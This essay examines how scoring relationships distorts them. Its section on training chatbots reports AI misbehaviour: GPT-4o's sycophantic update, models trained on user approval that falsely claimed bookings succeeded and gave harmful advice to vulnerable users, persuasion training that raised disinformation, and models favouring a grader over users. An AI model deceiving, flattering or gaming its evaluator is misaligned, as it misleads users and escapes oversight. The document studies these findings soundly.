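The survey model improves on fixed multipliers for groups and strangers because it is trained on people's own judgements of closeness. However, it uses only one person's answer about each pair, and friendships are often one-sided. The activity model still has the older weakness that how often people respond to each other may not reflect how close they are. Someone may respond often to a colleague's jokes and rarely to her sister's videos.

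Meta uses the closeness estimates to choose whose likes to display. It optimizes the ranking for engagement with the video, including watch time, comments and likes, rather than for making people closer. Meta reports that people who see the bubbles watch and interact more, and rate videos with bubbles higher in surveys. It does not report whether they feel any closer to the friends whose names appear.

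## Training AI systems on scores for rapport, approval and persuasion

When developers train a chatbot on a social score, the score shapes what the chatbot writes, whereas Facebook's score could only reorder posts that people had already written. In a common set-up, the chatbot writes several replies to the same message, a reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the chatbot more likely to write replies like the highest-scoring ones.

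*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a reward model as a lossy summary, because it reduces many qualities to one number and can give very different replies the same score. If a truthful reassurance to a worried user and a false one both score 8 out of 10, training favours whichever is easier to produce.

### Scoring every line of a conversation

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, used this approach to teach a model social skills. They worked in Sotopia, a simulated environment where two language models play characters with private goals. In one scene, Naomi and Sophia are camping on a cold night with a single blanket, and Naomi wants Sophia to share it. The training had four steps:

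1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played both characters in conversations based on 100 scenarios.
2. GPT-4o read each finished conversation and scored every line for how much it helped the speaker to reach her goal, improve the relationship and learn something new.
3. Yu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the average of these three scores from the conversation up to that line.
4. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to imitate GPT-4o's conversations and then practised, with the reward model scoring each line it wrote.

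Each score in the second step is the outcome of the conversation multiplied by the line's share of the maximum credit. If Naomi ended with 9 out of 10 for her goal and a line earned two thirds of the maximum credit, the line scores 6. Min-max scaling puts the three components on one scale, and the reward is their unweighted average. The trained model's final goal score was 7.81 when GPT-4o could read the whole conversation before scoring each line, compared with 6.69 when GPT-4o couldn't see what followed the line.

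Yu and colleagues tested the trained models on 14 hard scenarios, pairing them with the model trained only to imitate. GPT-4o scored goals from 0 to 10, relationships from −5 to 5, and secret-keeping from −10 (leaking a critical secret) to 0.

| Training | Goal | Relationship | Secret-keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.76 | 2.49 | 0.00 |
| Goal reward | 7.21 | 2.49 | 0.00 |
| Relationship reward | 7.24 | 3.61 | −0.01 |
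| Three-part reward | 7.81 | 3.41 | −0.26 |

Training on the relationship score alone raised the goal score as much as training on the goal itself, so optimising one proxy helped with another. The three-part reward raised the goal score further, but the result was sensitive to the reward's weights and components. Doubling the weight on the goal lowered the goal score from 7.81 to 7.05. Adding a fourth component, for how believable the character was, lowered it to 6.30, below the score for imitation alone. Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe the choice of weights in their main text as having little impact.

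### GPT-4o's opinion and people's opinion

GPT-4o supplied the scores behind the reward model and also judged the results, so a model could do well by learning what GPT-4o scores highly. Yu and colleagues therefore asked four in-house annotators to score goal completion too. The annotators read 28 conversations for each kind of training, with two annotators per conversation, and didn't know which model had produced which lines. The first row of the table shows results for an earlier method that trains a model on the best of its own conversations.

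| Model | GPT-4o's score | People's score | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.67 |
| Goal reward | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.75 |
| Three-part reward | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.87 |

Between the first two rows, the score GPT-4o gives rises by 0.37 and the score people give rises by 0.39. Between the last two, GPT-4o's score rises by 0.60 but people's rises by only 0.09, so people saw little of the improvement that Yu and colleagues credit to the three-part reward.

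This result is consistent with reward hacking, but 28 conversations are too few to establish it. If the scores of individual conversations have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two 28-conversation averages has a standard error of about half a point. The human scores would then be compatible with either a true gain of 0.60 or no gain.

Yu and colleagues argue that their model is not hacking the reward and offer three kinds of evidence. The first is that it beat the goal-only model with five different partners, by 0.54 to 0.84 points with four of them but by only 0.10 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model is therefore unlikely to have merely learned one partner's weaknesses, though GPT-4o was still the judge.

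They also tried different judges, and all five preferred the three-part model, by 0.56 to 0.90 points, so the preference was not peculiar to GPT-4o. But all five were language models, and research on ensembles of reward models has shown that such models can make the same mistakes. The gain in the annotators' ratings was 0.09, smaller than the gain from any of the five judges.

The third argument is that GPT-4o's scores matched people's most closely for the three-part model, with a correlation of 0.87. A correlation measures whether GPT-4o and people rank conversations similarly, so it would not change if GPT-4o added two points to every score. GPT-4o's average score was 1.41 points higher than people's for the goal-only model and 1.92 points higher for the three-part model. The high correlation therefore supports using GPT-4o's scores to choose between conversations, but it is little evidence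 of whether the average improved.

When Yu and colleagues replaced the goal reward with the three-part one, the average line grew from 52 words to 77. They interpret this as richer conversation, and it may be, but a preference for length is one of the most common flaws in learned judges, and the researchers did not test whether this explains the gain. The three-part model also revealed more secrets, and the secret-keeping score across all 90 scenarios fell from −0.06 to −0.61, the equivalent of a critical leak in about one conversation in sixteen. The reward did not cover secrets, and people often make friends by confiding, so a model trained to build rapport and exchange knowledge could easily learn to say too much.

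Yu and colleagues kept the relationship score in the reward because it helped with goal completion. In the example they highlight, Naomi sympathises with Sophia on the way to getting half the blanket. Using rapport this way need not be bad, since sharing a blanket may suit both campers. But a high relationship score means only that GPT-4o rated the two as having grown closer, based on the transcript. Yu and colleagues warn that existing tests may miss manipulation, and they leave conversations with real people to future work.

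### Credit for what a line makes possible

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, kept the three components but changed how they assign credit to each line. They objected that Sotopia-RL uses a language model to divide credit intuitively and considers only how the conversation turned out. A tactful opening may deserve credit even if the speaker later wastes it.

Feng and colleagues use the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. If a character speaks three lines, they can be added to the conversation in six orders. Suppose the second line adds 1.2 points in the two orders where it comes first, 0.8 and 1.0 in the two where it comes in the middle, and 0.6 in the two where it comes last. Its credit is the average over all six orders, 0.9. To score a set of lines, they rebuild the conversation with only those lines and the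 replies to them, have two models finish it twice, and average the scores. A conversation with 16 lines has 65,536 possible sets, so they sample at most 200.

Feng and colleagues' model scored 7.18 for goals on the hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner. They report 6.68 for Sotopia-RL, based on their own rerun on the same hardware. Yu and colleagues had reported 7.17 for the same test, which would reduce the improvement from 0.50 to 0.01. Feng and colleagues also found that weights of 0.5 for the goal, 0.3 for the relationship and 0.2 for knowledge worked slightly better than equal weights, whereas equal weights had worked better in the earlier experiments. The evidence so far doesn't settle how much rapport should count, even when the only aim is to achieve the goal.

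Five annotators rated the new model's replies as more strategic than Sotopia-RL's, at 4.06 out of 5 against 3.41. Replies earned the top mark for "expert-level strategy" with several tactical elements, such as framing and timing. The annotators were not asked whether the characters ended on better terms.

One of the paper's chosen examples does suggest that the new reward model is more sensitive to relationships. Sophia, now on holiday with her partner Eli, has back pain. Eli offers to find her a mattress topper and extra pillows, and she thanks him warmly and asks to sleep in separate beds. Other reward models gave her reply a high score for politeness. The new one rated it neutral, because asking for separate beds straight after his offers might feel like a rejection.

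### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Real users have also supplied rewards for training, not just simulated characters like Sotopia's. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of honesty *sycophancy*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

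According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training combines many reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The update described in the paper added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

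An invented example shows how adding a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can favor flattery even if the primary signal stays the same. A user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.5 from the thumbs signal, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal 0.3, the honest answer scores higher, 0.95 to 0.87. If the thumbs signal's weight rises to 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.14 to 1.10.

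OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It has not published the weights or reported retraining the model without the thumbs signal. It also suspects that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases. The company's first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed "short-term feedback" and neglect of how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

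The decision to launch is better documented. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' reactions and later said this was the wrong decision. The trial recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it largely measured the kind of approval that the model had just been trained to win. The testers' unease was closer to a measure that the model had not been trained on. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when the metrics look good.

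### Finding the users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied what heavier training on approval might do. They repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users and retrained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on those ratings. The users wanted support with personal problems, help booking tickets, advice on risky choices, or answers to political questions.

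The model started out almost entirely well behaved, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, the ticket-buying software failed, but the user couldn't see that. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In the support task, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted to hear that.

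Most real people would not reward harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues reran the support task with only 2% of users rewarding it. Those users had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful advice and everyone else sound advice, even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something else set these users apart. A check of 1,000 typical conversations would include only about 20 with people at risk, and average satisfaction would look excellent.

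The obvious precautions worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and with 2% of users at risk the scores matched those of the original model. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

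These users were language models instructed to reward certain things, so the experiment shows what training can produce if such people exist, not how common they are. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of disempowerment by AI assistants, analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The patterns included confirming users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, passing firm moral judgement on people outside the conversation, and writing entire personal messages that users seemed to send word for word.

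Conversations with more potential for disempowerment also got higher approval ratings from users, which Williams and colleagues had to assume. This is a correlation, and people may be more grateful for any help with a personal crisis than for help with a spreadsheet. But a developer who trained on those ratings would reward whatever the highly rated conversations had in common, including the harmful part. The study also found that conversations with potential for disempowerment became more common over time.

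### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win sales, votes and social media engagement. Each model wrote two versions of a sales pitch for a product, a campaign statement for a candidate or a post about a news story, and 20 simulated people chose the version they preferred. One training method had the model imitate the winning versions. A second, called text feedback, also had it predict what the audience would say about both versions. The models' instructions told them to stay truthful, and El and Zou used GPT-4o to check what they wrote for false or harmful content.

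The table gives results for text feedback. An untrained model would win half its contests against itself, so 50% means no improvement.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Harm measured | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | False product claims | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | False product claims | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
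| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which attracted more readers and contained less disinformation, so a model can sometimes become both more appealing and more accurate.

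The increases vary widely. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, an increase of about 31 false posts per thousand. One of these posts gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the reported figure was 78. Llama's false product claims rose by 14%, but that is about three extra pitches among the 1,024 test products, which could easily be chance.

The paper's summary makes some of the trade-offs look sharper than they were. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from training models to imitate winners and the deception figure from training with text feedback. With imitation alone, Llama's false claims rose by 5.7%. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The social media figures all come from the same model and training method.

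El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Persuasiveness learned on simulated customers therefore carried over to human ones. The participants judged which description would make someone more likely to buy, and they could not tell from the text alone whether a description's claims were true, such as whether the watch case was silicone.

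### Warm answers and wrong answers

The audience's choices in these experiments could reward flattery and falsehood, even though nobody asked for either. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained models without using an audience's choices. They took answers from real chatbot conversations, had each one rewritten in a warmer style meant to keep the same content, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewrites. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports a training set of 1,617 conversations. The training used no reward model, so this was not reward hacking in the usual sense.

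The warm models made more mistakes on questions with known answers. Across general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between warm and original models depended on what the user said:

- It was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad.
- It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France.
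- It was only 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so a general loss of ability does not explain their errors. Shorter answers do not explain them either. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth, rather than retraining itself, caused the warm models' errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

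The researchers' explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting one another, and a model that learns the first habit from human text picks up the second. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions, including trustworthiness. By that definition, the training made the models seem more trustworthy while making them less reliable. The result applies to one way of making models warm, and training that rewards accuracy and warmth together might avoid much of the loss in reliability.

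### Pleasing the grader

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, predicted this kind of trouble in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. Because machine learning keeps what scores well, he expected it to help people much more with goals that are easy to measure than with goals that are not. Persuasion is easy to measure, because a developer can test a thousand messages and count how many people change their vote. The developer has no similar count for how well a message helps someone work out which candidate deserves the vote. Christiano thought people would cope for a while by noticing problems and improving the measures, until the systems became too complex for them to follow.

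The evidence since then mostly fits the first part of this story. Models got better at winning votes, sales and approval, and often became less honest. The GPT-4o episode looks like the coping stage, since people noticed the flattery within days and OpenAI withdrew the update. Williams and colleagues' experiment suggests how coping could fail, because most people would see nothing wrong with a model that misbehaves with only one user in fifty. But this training doesn't always do harm. Training on rapport helped Sotopia's characters reach their goals, and one of El and Zou's models became more truthful as it gained readers.

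Christiano's argument about measurement applies even if a model has no representation of who is scoring it. A flattering chatbot may just have picked up a habit that happened to score well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a further step, in which a model learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task and to work on satisfying the evaluator.

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested for this directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions followed the grader more often, so reinforcement learning had apparently strengthened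 a general tendency to do whatever earns a good grade.

The distinction affects what a better social score can achieve. If a chatbot has only a habit of flattery, replacing the thumbs-up with a more accurate measure of rapport should gradually train the habit away. If it acts on its beliefs about the grader, it may change its manner as soon as it learns of the new measure, but be no more honest in conversations it doesn't expect to be graded. The experiment covered only one model's training, and the researchers had planted the model's beliefs, so the result doesn't show how often the chatbots people use behave this way. Christiano's essay also warned that training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. The result supports this warning less than the first, because pursuing a good grade is a different and narrower aim.

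## How scoring a relationship changes the relationship

Suppose the woman from the opening example tells her oldest friend that she aims for forty contacts a week. He realises that Thursday's dinner was one of them. The count was accurate and she gave up nothing important to be there, yet he may enjoy the next dinner less. She may also start to care more about reaching forty than about him. People have long suspected, too, that friendship cannot be gained by aiming at it. In each case the friendship itself suffers, and a more accurate count would not help.

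### A minimum as a sign of distrust

The evidence on how people react to being controlled comes mostly from strangers playing for money. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) describes an experiment in which one person, the agent, had 120 points and chose how many to pass to another, the principal, who received double that number. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave him free or require him to pass on a small minimum. An agent who cares only about money passes on nothing if he is free and exactly the minimum if he is not, so a principal who expects selfishness should always set a minimum.

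Most agents passed on less when the principal set a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust. This reaction can leave the principal worse off. Suppose the minimum is 10 and the principal receives double what the agent passes on. A selfish agent passes on 10 instead of nothing, so the principal gains 20 points. But a generous agent who would have passed on 25 may take offence and pass on only 12, so the principal loses 26. A higher minimum gets more out of the selfish agent and limits how far the offended one can cut back. This may be why the principals' earnings did not rise or fall steadily as control became stricter.

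*Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) reports four repetitions of the low and medium minimums, with 476 people. Agents again held back when controlled, but usually not by enough to cancel the benefit of the minimum. In questionnaires about imaginary jobs, however, people reacted to control much as they had in the original study. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then ran the game with 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose, and the costs of control clearly outweighed the benefits. When giving costs them nothing, people may claim they would give a great deal if trusted, so control can reduce their claimed giving by more. People's answers about control are therefore a poor guide to how much they will actually hold back.

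These pairs had no history. In *Adverse effects of control*, Herz and Zihlmann (2025) came closer to a real relationship by introducing control partway through a job for workers on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Performance fell, mainly on the difficult tasks and mainly among workers who had put in more effort than the pay called for.

It also seems to matter whether the minimum is one-sided. In a version of the game where the pair had an informal agreement, the hidden cost disappeared if the minimum bound both of them. The woman's friend never agreed to be one of forty, but two friends who promise to ring each other every Sunday have both agreed to a minimum, so neither has much reason to take it as an insult.

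### The day-care fine

Parents and teachers at a day-care centre have a continuing relationship. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. Six centres chosen at random then announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Twelve weeks later the six centres withdrew the fine without giving a reason.

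The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week, calculated from the figures for each centre.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness rose for three or four weeks after the fine began, levelled off at about twice its old rate, and stayed high when the fine ended. The fine was low compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter earned, or the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would have kept parents punctual.

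"A Fine Is a Price" offers two kinds of explanation for why more parents came late after day-care centers introduced a fine. In one, parents had seen the teacher who waited as a generous person whose patience they should not abuse. Once lateness had a price, they could buy as much of it as they wanted without guilt. In the other, parents had been unsure what would happen if they were late too often, because the contract did not mention lateness, and some may have feared losing their place. They learned from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels.

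Only the guilt explanation involves a change in how parents saw the teacher. If the information explanation is right, parents merely found out that the manager was lenient, and we learn little about friendship from the result. The information explanation also accounts better for the last four weeks, since parents could not unlearn what they had found out. To explain those weeks by guilt, Gneezy and Rustichini have to assume that people still treat something as a commodity after its price drops to zero. They conclude that their data cannot rule out either explanation.

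Another of their experiments gives some support to the idea of a price. They paid people 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Those offered an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra. The experiment had no manager whose leniency people could test. The trivial payment seems to have turned something people felt they owed the experimenter into badly paid work.

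### When fines work

A French town got the opposite result. In January 2013 Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began fining parents who were late to collect children from its 32 leisure centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, found that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. They credit three features of the scheme:

- The town consulted the people affected, and parents sat on the working group.
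- It justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff, and said little about money.
- The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

The three came at the same time, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. Both explanations of the Haifa result predict an improvement, because the French parents heard a moral reason to be punctual and knew that something worse than a fine could follow. Other changes in the town could also explain the difference between one year and the next.

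People asked in online surveys to imagine a day-care fine say it would make them late less often, and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. They may not know how they would behave, but their answers are a reason not to assume the Haifa result is typical.

*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) provides the most useful evidence about friendship, because it separated people by how much they cared about others. Participants received money for agreeing to do a task. If they broke the agreement, they kept the money, but a partner had to do extra work. Some participants faced no fine for this, some a low fine, and some a fine in proportion to the extra work. Any fine went to the partner. Self-interested people performed better when there was a fine and people who cared about others performed worse, so average performance was the same in all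 three groups.

Kornhauser and colleagues then sent the fine to the experimenter instead of the partner, and the people who cared about others became more reliable. Paying the person they had let down had apparently made the breach feel like a fair purchase. Suppose two friends agree that whoever cancels a dinner pays the other £10. By this account, the payment lets them buy the right to cancel, whereas £10 to a charity would remain a penalty. Since friends presumably care about each other, the average over all participants understates the risk for them.

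### Mistaking the count for closeness

A score can also change the person who keeps it. A manager who is responsible for customer satisfaction and watches survey results may, after a while, treat those results as if they were satisfaction. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, named this *surrogation*, which, unlike gaming, is not deliberate.

In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that managers were most prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of the company's strategy, and less prone when it depended on several. Some of the tendency remained without such pay, and even when favouring the measure cost managers money, so greed does not fully explain it.

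Choi and colleagues' preferred explanation is *attribute substitution*, the habit of answering a hard question by answering an easier one without noticing. It happens only when a quality is hard to judge, a related one comes readily to mind, and the person makes no conscious effort to keep them apart. Closeness is hard to judge, but the woman can see her count on her phone, so if someone asks how her friendships are going, she will think of "thirty-eight this week" first.

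Later experiments found that showing managers a measure can have this effect even if nobody pays them for it, so keeping a private tally carries some risk. People paid on one measure also tended to make decisions that favoured it first, and then to become more convinced that it drove the result they wanted. They may have been adjusting their beliefs to fit their earlier decisions.

*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found less surrogation among managers who had helped select the strategy, but only taking part in the discussion did not have this effect. The woman chose friendship as her goal, so she should be somewhat protected. Someone whose phone shows her a "connection score" she never asked for would be less protected. NC State ERM Initiative's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*, which summarises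 an article on Wells Fargo's sales culture, recommends using several metrics, although all of them may leave out the same thing.

### Value capture

Surrogation is a mistake that evidence can correct. If the woman learns that she has nobody to call in a crisis, she will see that forty contacts were not the same as close friends. Evidence may not correct what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls *value capture*, in which a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and lets that version take over her reasoning. For example, someone buys a step counter for her health and ends up wanting steps for their own sake. If the woman's values were captured in this way, she could accept that her friendships are no closer and still feel that forty-two contacts made it a good week.

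Nguyen thinks people are vulnerable because a clear result like "I reached forty" is easier to defend, to others or to oneself, than "I think Anna and I understand each other better". People normally adjust their values as they learn what suits them and those around them. Part of his complaint is that a person who adopts a metric leaves this to its designer and gets a value made for everybody. Nguyen's 2026 book, *The Score*, compares this with games, where scoring is often a delight. A card player can care intensely about points for an evening and forget them on the way home, whereas a weekly contact count has no set end.

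In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that something is wrong but doubts that distortion alone explains it. Every proxy distorts, and people often need one anyway. A lonely man with a crude target for phone calls may be much better off than without one. So Neth asks when maximising a proxy produces worse results by the original values.

Neth starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that every quality a proxy omits ends at its minimum. He replaces their conditions for serious harm, which exclude cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get, with *Actual Balance*. Under this condition, some omitted quality must currently be above its minimum, and every attainable situation with that quality at its minimum must be worse than the present one.

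One of Neth's examples shows the difference this makes when applied to the earlier case of the woman whose social life has breadth *x* and depth *y*. Her goal is still *x* + *y*, but her limited time now means that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, and neither *x* nor *y* can be negative. If she maximises breadth alone, she ends up with a breadth of about 4.25 and a depth of zero.

| Start | Total at the start | Total after maximising breadth | Change |
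|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of each | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 |
| 3 of each | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 |

Actual Balance holds only for the second start. In this model, chasing contacts is therefore more dangerous for someone who already has good friendships than for someone with little to lose. From either start, she ends 2.40 short of the best possible total, 6.64. Neth calls this shortfall the *ideal proxy loss*. It is also the most she should be willing to give up, in the same units, to find out what she really values and pursue that instead.

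Neth concludes that value capture is often bad because maximising a proxy eventually makes things worse, and says this vindicates Nguyen's idea. The result doesn't establish how soon the losses begin, and a proxy may do good for years before then.

I think the two accounts still describe different problems, because Neth's model keeps the true values fixed while value capture changes what the person wants.

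The difference matters for one remedy Neth considers, a form of early stopping that relies on an overall sense of whether things are getting better or worse. This wouldn't help a woman whose values have been captured by a count, because she would judge by the count, which is going up. Nguyen's complaint would also apply if a borrowed target happened to improve all her friendships. She would have lost nothing by Neth's standard, but she would still have let somebody else decide what to care about.

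### Friendship as a by-product

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described states that are "essentially by-products". They come about only as side effects of actions people take for other reasons, and trying to produce them directly gets in the way. Trying hard to fall asleep keeps a man awake. Someone who tries to be spontaneous is not being spontaneous, and an obvious attempt to impress people seldom impresses them. Elster allowed for indirect methods, such as a sleeping pill, which works because the man can then stop trying.

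An example published by the philosopher Michael Stocker in 1976 suggests that an act of friendship depends partly on its motive. You are in hospital, and Smith crosses town to see you. You are touched until you learn that he came because he thought it was his duty. A visit made to raise a contact count seems worse still. The agents in Kosfeld and Falk's game reacted to a minimum they could see, but a visit like this lacks something even if you never learn the reason for it, because it was not made for your sake.

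But people often make friends on purpose. A newcomer to a city decides she needs friends, joins a choir, invites another alto to lunch, and two years later has someone she can call at three in the morning. If friendship were a by-product in Elster's strict sense, her plan should have defeated itself. It worked because it only had to get her to the choir and the lunch. Once there, she had to become interested in the other woman, and wanting a friend doesn't prevent that. It may even help by making her pay attention.

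So deliberate effort is compatible with friendship, but some of the motives behind it are a problem. One way to tell the motives apart is to ask what she would do if an act added nothing to her score. For instance, spending an evening with her old friend during his divorce raises none of the score's components. If she goes anyway, the score is at most a reminder, like a birthday in a calendar. If she stays away for that reason, her earlier visits were for the score. Her diary could look the same in both cases until he needs something that doesn't raise her score.

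Most friendships rest on mixed motives, including loneliness, amusement and the hope of help in return. Adding a score need not spoil a friendship, but it does if the new motive displaces the old ones, as the fine apparently did among the more considerate people in Kornhauser and colleagues' experiment. None of these experiments followed friends who kept score of each other, so how often this happens in friendships is unknown.

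Trust depends less on motive. Customers can rely on a shopkeeper who keeps his promises only to protect his reputation, as long as honesty benefits him. They need him to have a better motive only when he could cheat them unnoticed. People can also deliberately become trustworthy by consistently keeping their promises. Making promises is not enough, since recipients in the Harvard trust game who made a promise returned no more than those who did not. Someone who tracks the share of promises she keeps could still raise it by promising only what is easy.

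Influence depends less on motive than friendship or trust does. If a woman persuades her club to lower its fee, the members pay less even if she did it only because she likes winning votes.

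## Ways to keep a social measure useful under pressure

Better design can make a score harder to raise by the wrong means, though it cannot repair a friendship that has become a chore. For example, a charity pays a part-time coordinator at a community garden, where sixty members share a tool shed, and will renew the grant if the members come to trust one another more. The garden's committee picks three proxies for trust: the share of members who say that most of the others can be trusted, the number of tools they lend one another from home, and the number who have left a spare key with another member. Nobody has tried to raise these numbers yet, but the coordinator's job will soon depend on them.

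### Four designs for one garden

Manheim recommends imagining how people would game a measure before adopting it. For example, the coordinator could inflate the score by running the survey straight after the summer party, logging loans between husbands and wives, or asking members to swap keys for a week. Manheim then describes several ways to make such tricks less rewarding, supporting them with examples rather than trials.

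With *secrecy*, the committee tells the coordinator that it wants more trust, but not how it will judge trust. He can then only do what he thinks will help. Secrecy works against deliberate gaming but doesn't improve a measure that was poor to begin with. It also wears off, because members know about any survey they fill in, and the coordinator may work out after one renewal that keys counted. Committee members who want the grant may also tell him. Secrecy therefore works best for a measure used once and then replaced, like an exam with new questions every year. Even then, Manheim points out, students who know the usual types of question have an advantage.

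*Randomisation* means leaving part of the measure to chance. Suppose an hour spent faking loans adds 6 points to the loans measure, while an hour spent organising a shared work day adds 3 points to each of the three measures. If only loans count, faking adds twice as many points as the work day. If the committee instead picks one of the three measures at random at the end of the year, faking adds an average of 2 points an hour and the work day adds 3.

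A fixed average of the three measures would give the same result, so the draw adds nothing if the coordinator cares only about his average score. It does deter a coordinator who can't risk one bad year, and the committee has to check only the measure it draws. But if faking became twice as easy, it would earn 4 points an hour under either scheme and again be the better use of his time. People may also think it unfair to lose a grant because of a random draw.

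*Diversification* adds measures of whatever the existing ones leave out. In Manheim's example, a school that weights reading and arithmetic at half each gives science, art and sport no weight. Even a crude measure of time spent on art gives the school less reason to cut art classes. Adding measures helps prevent neglect of what was left out, but not if the same trick works on every measure. Testing more subjects does not stop pupils cheating in tests, and a coordinator who keeps all the garden's records can falsify all three.

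The committee could also *decide the measure afterwards*. If it finds that forty of the year's fifty loans were between spouses, it can ignore loans. But a committee that likes the coordinator can also ignore whatever makes him look bad. Manheim suggests announcing the measures in advance and allowing the committee only to drop or reweight them, preferably with an outsider deciding. The threat of losing a component then discourages people from gaming it. The coordinator still has to wait until the end of the year to learn how he is doing.

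### Measures kept in reserve

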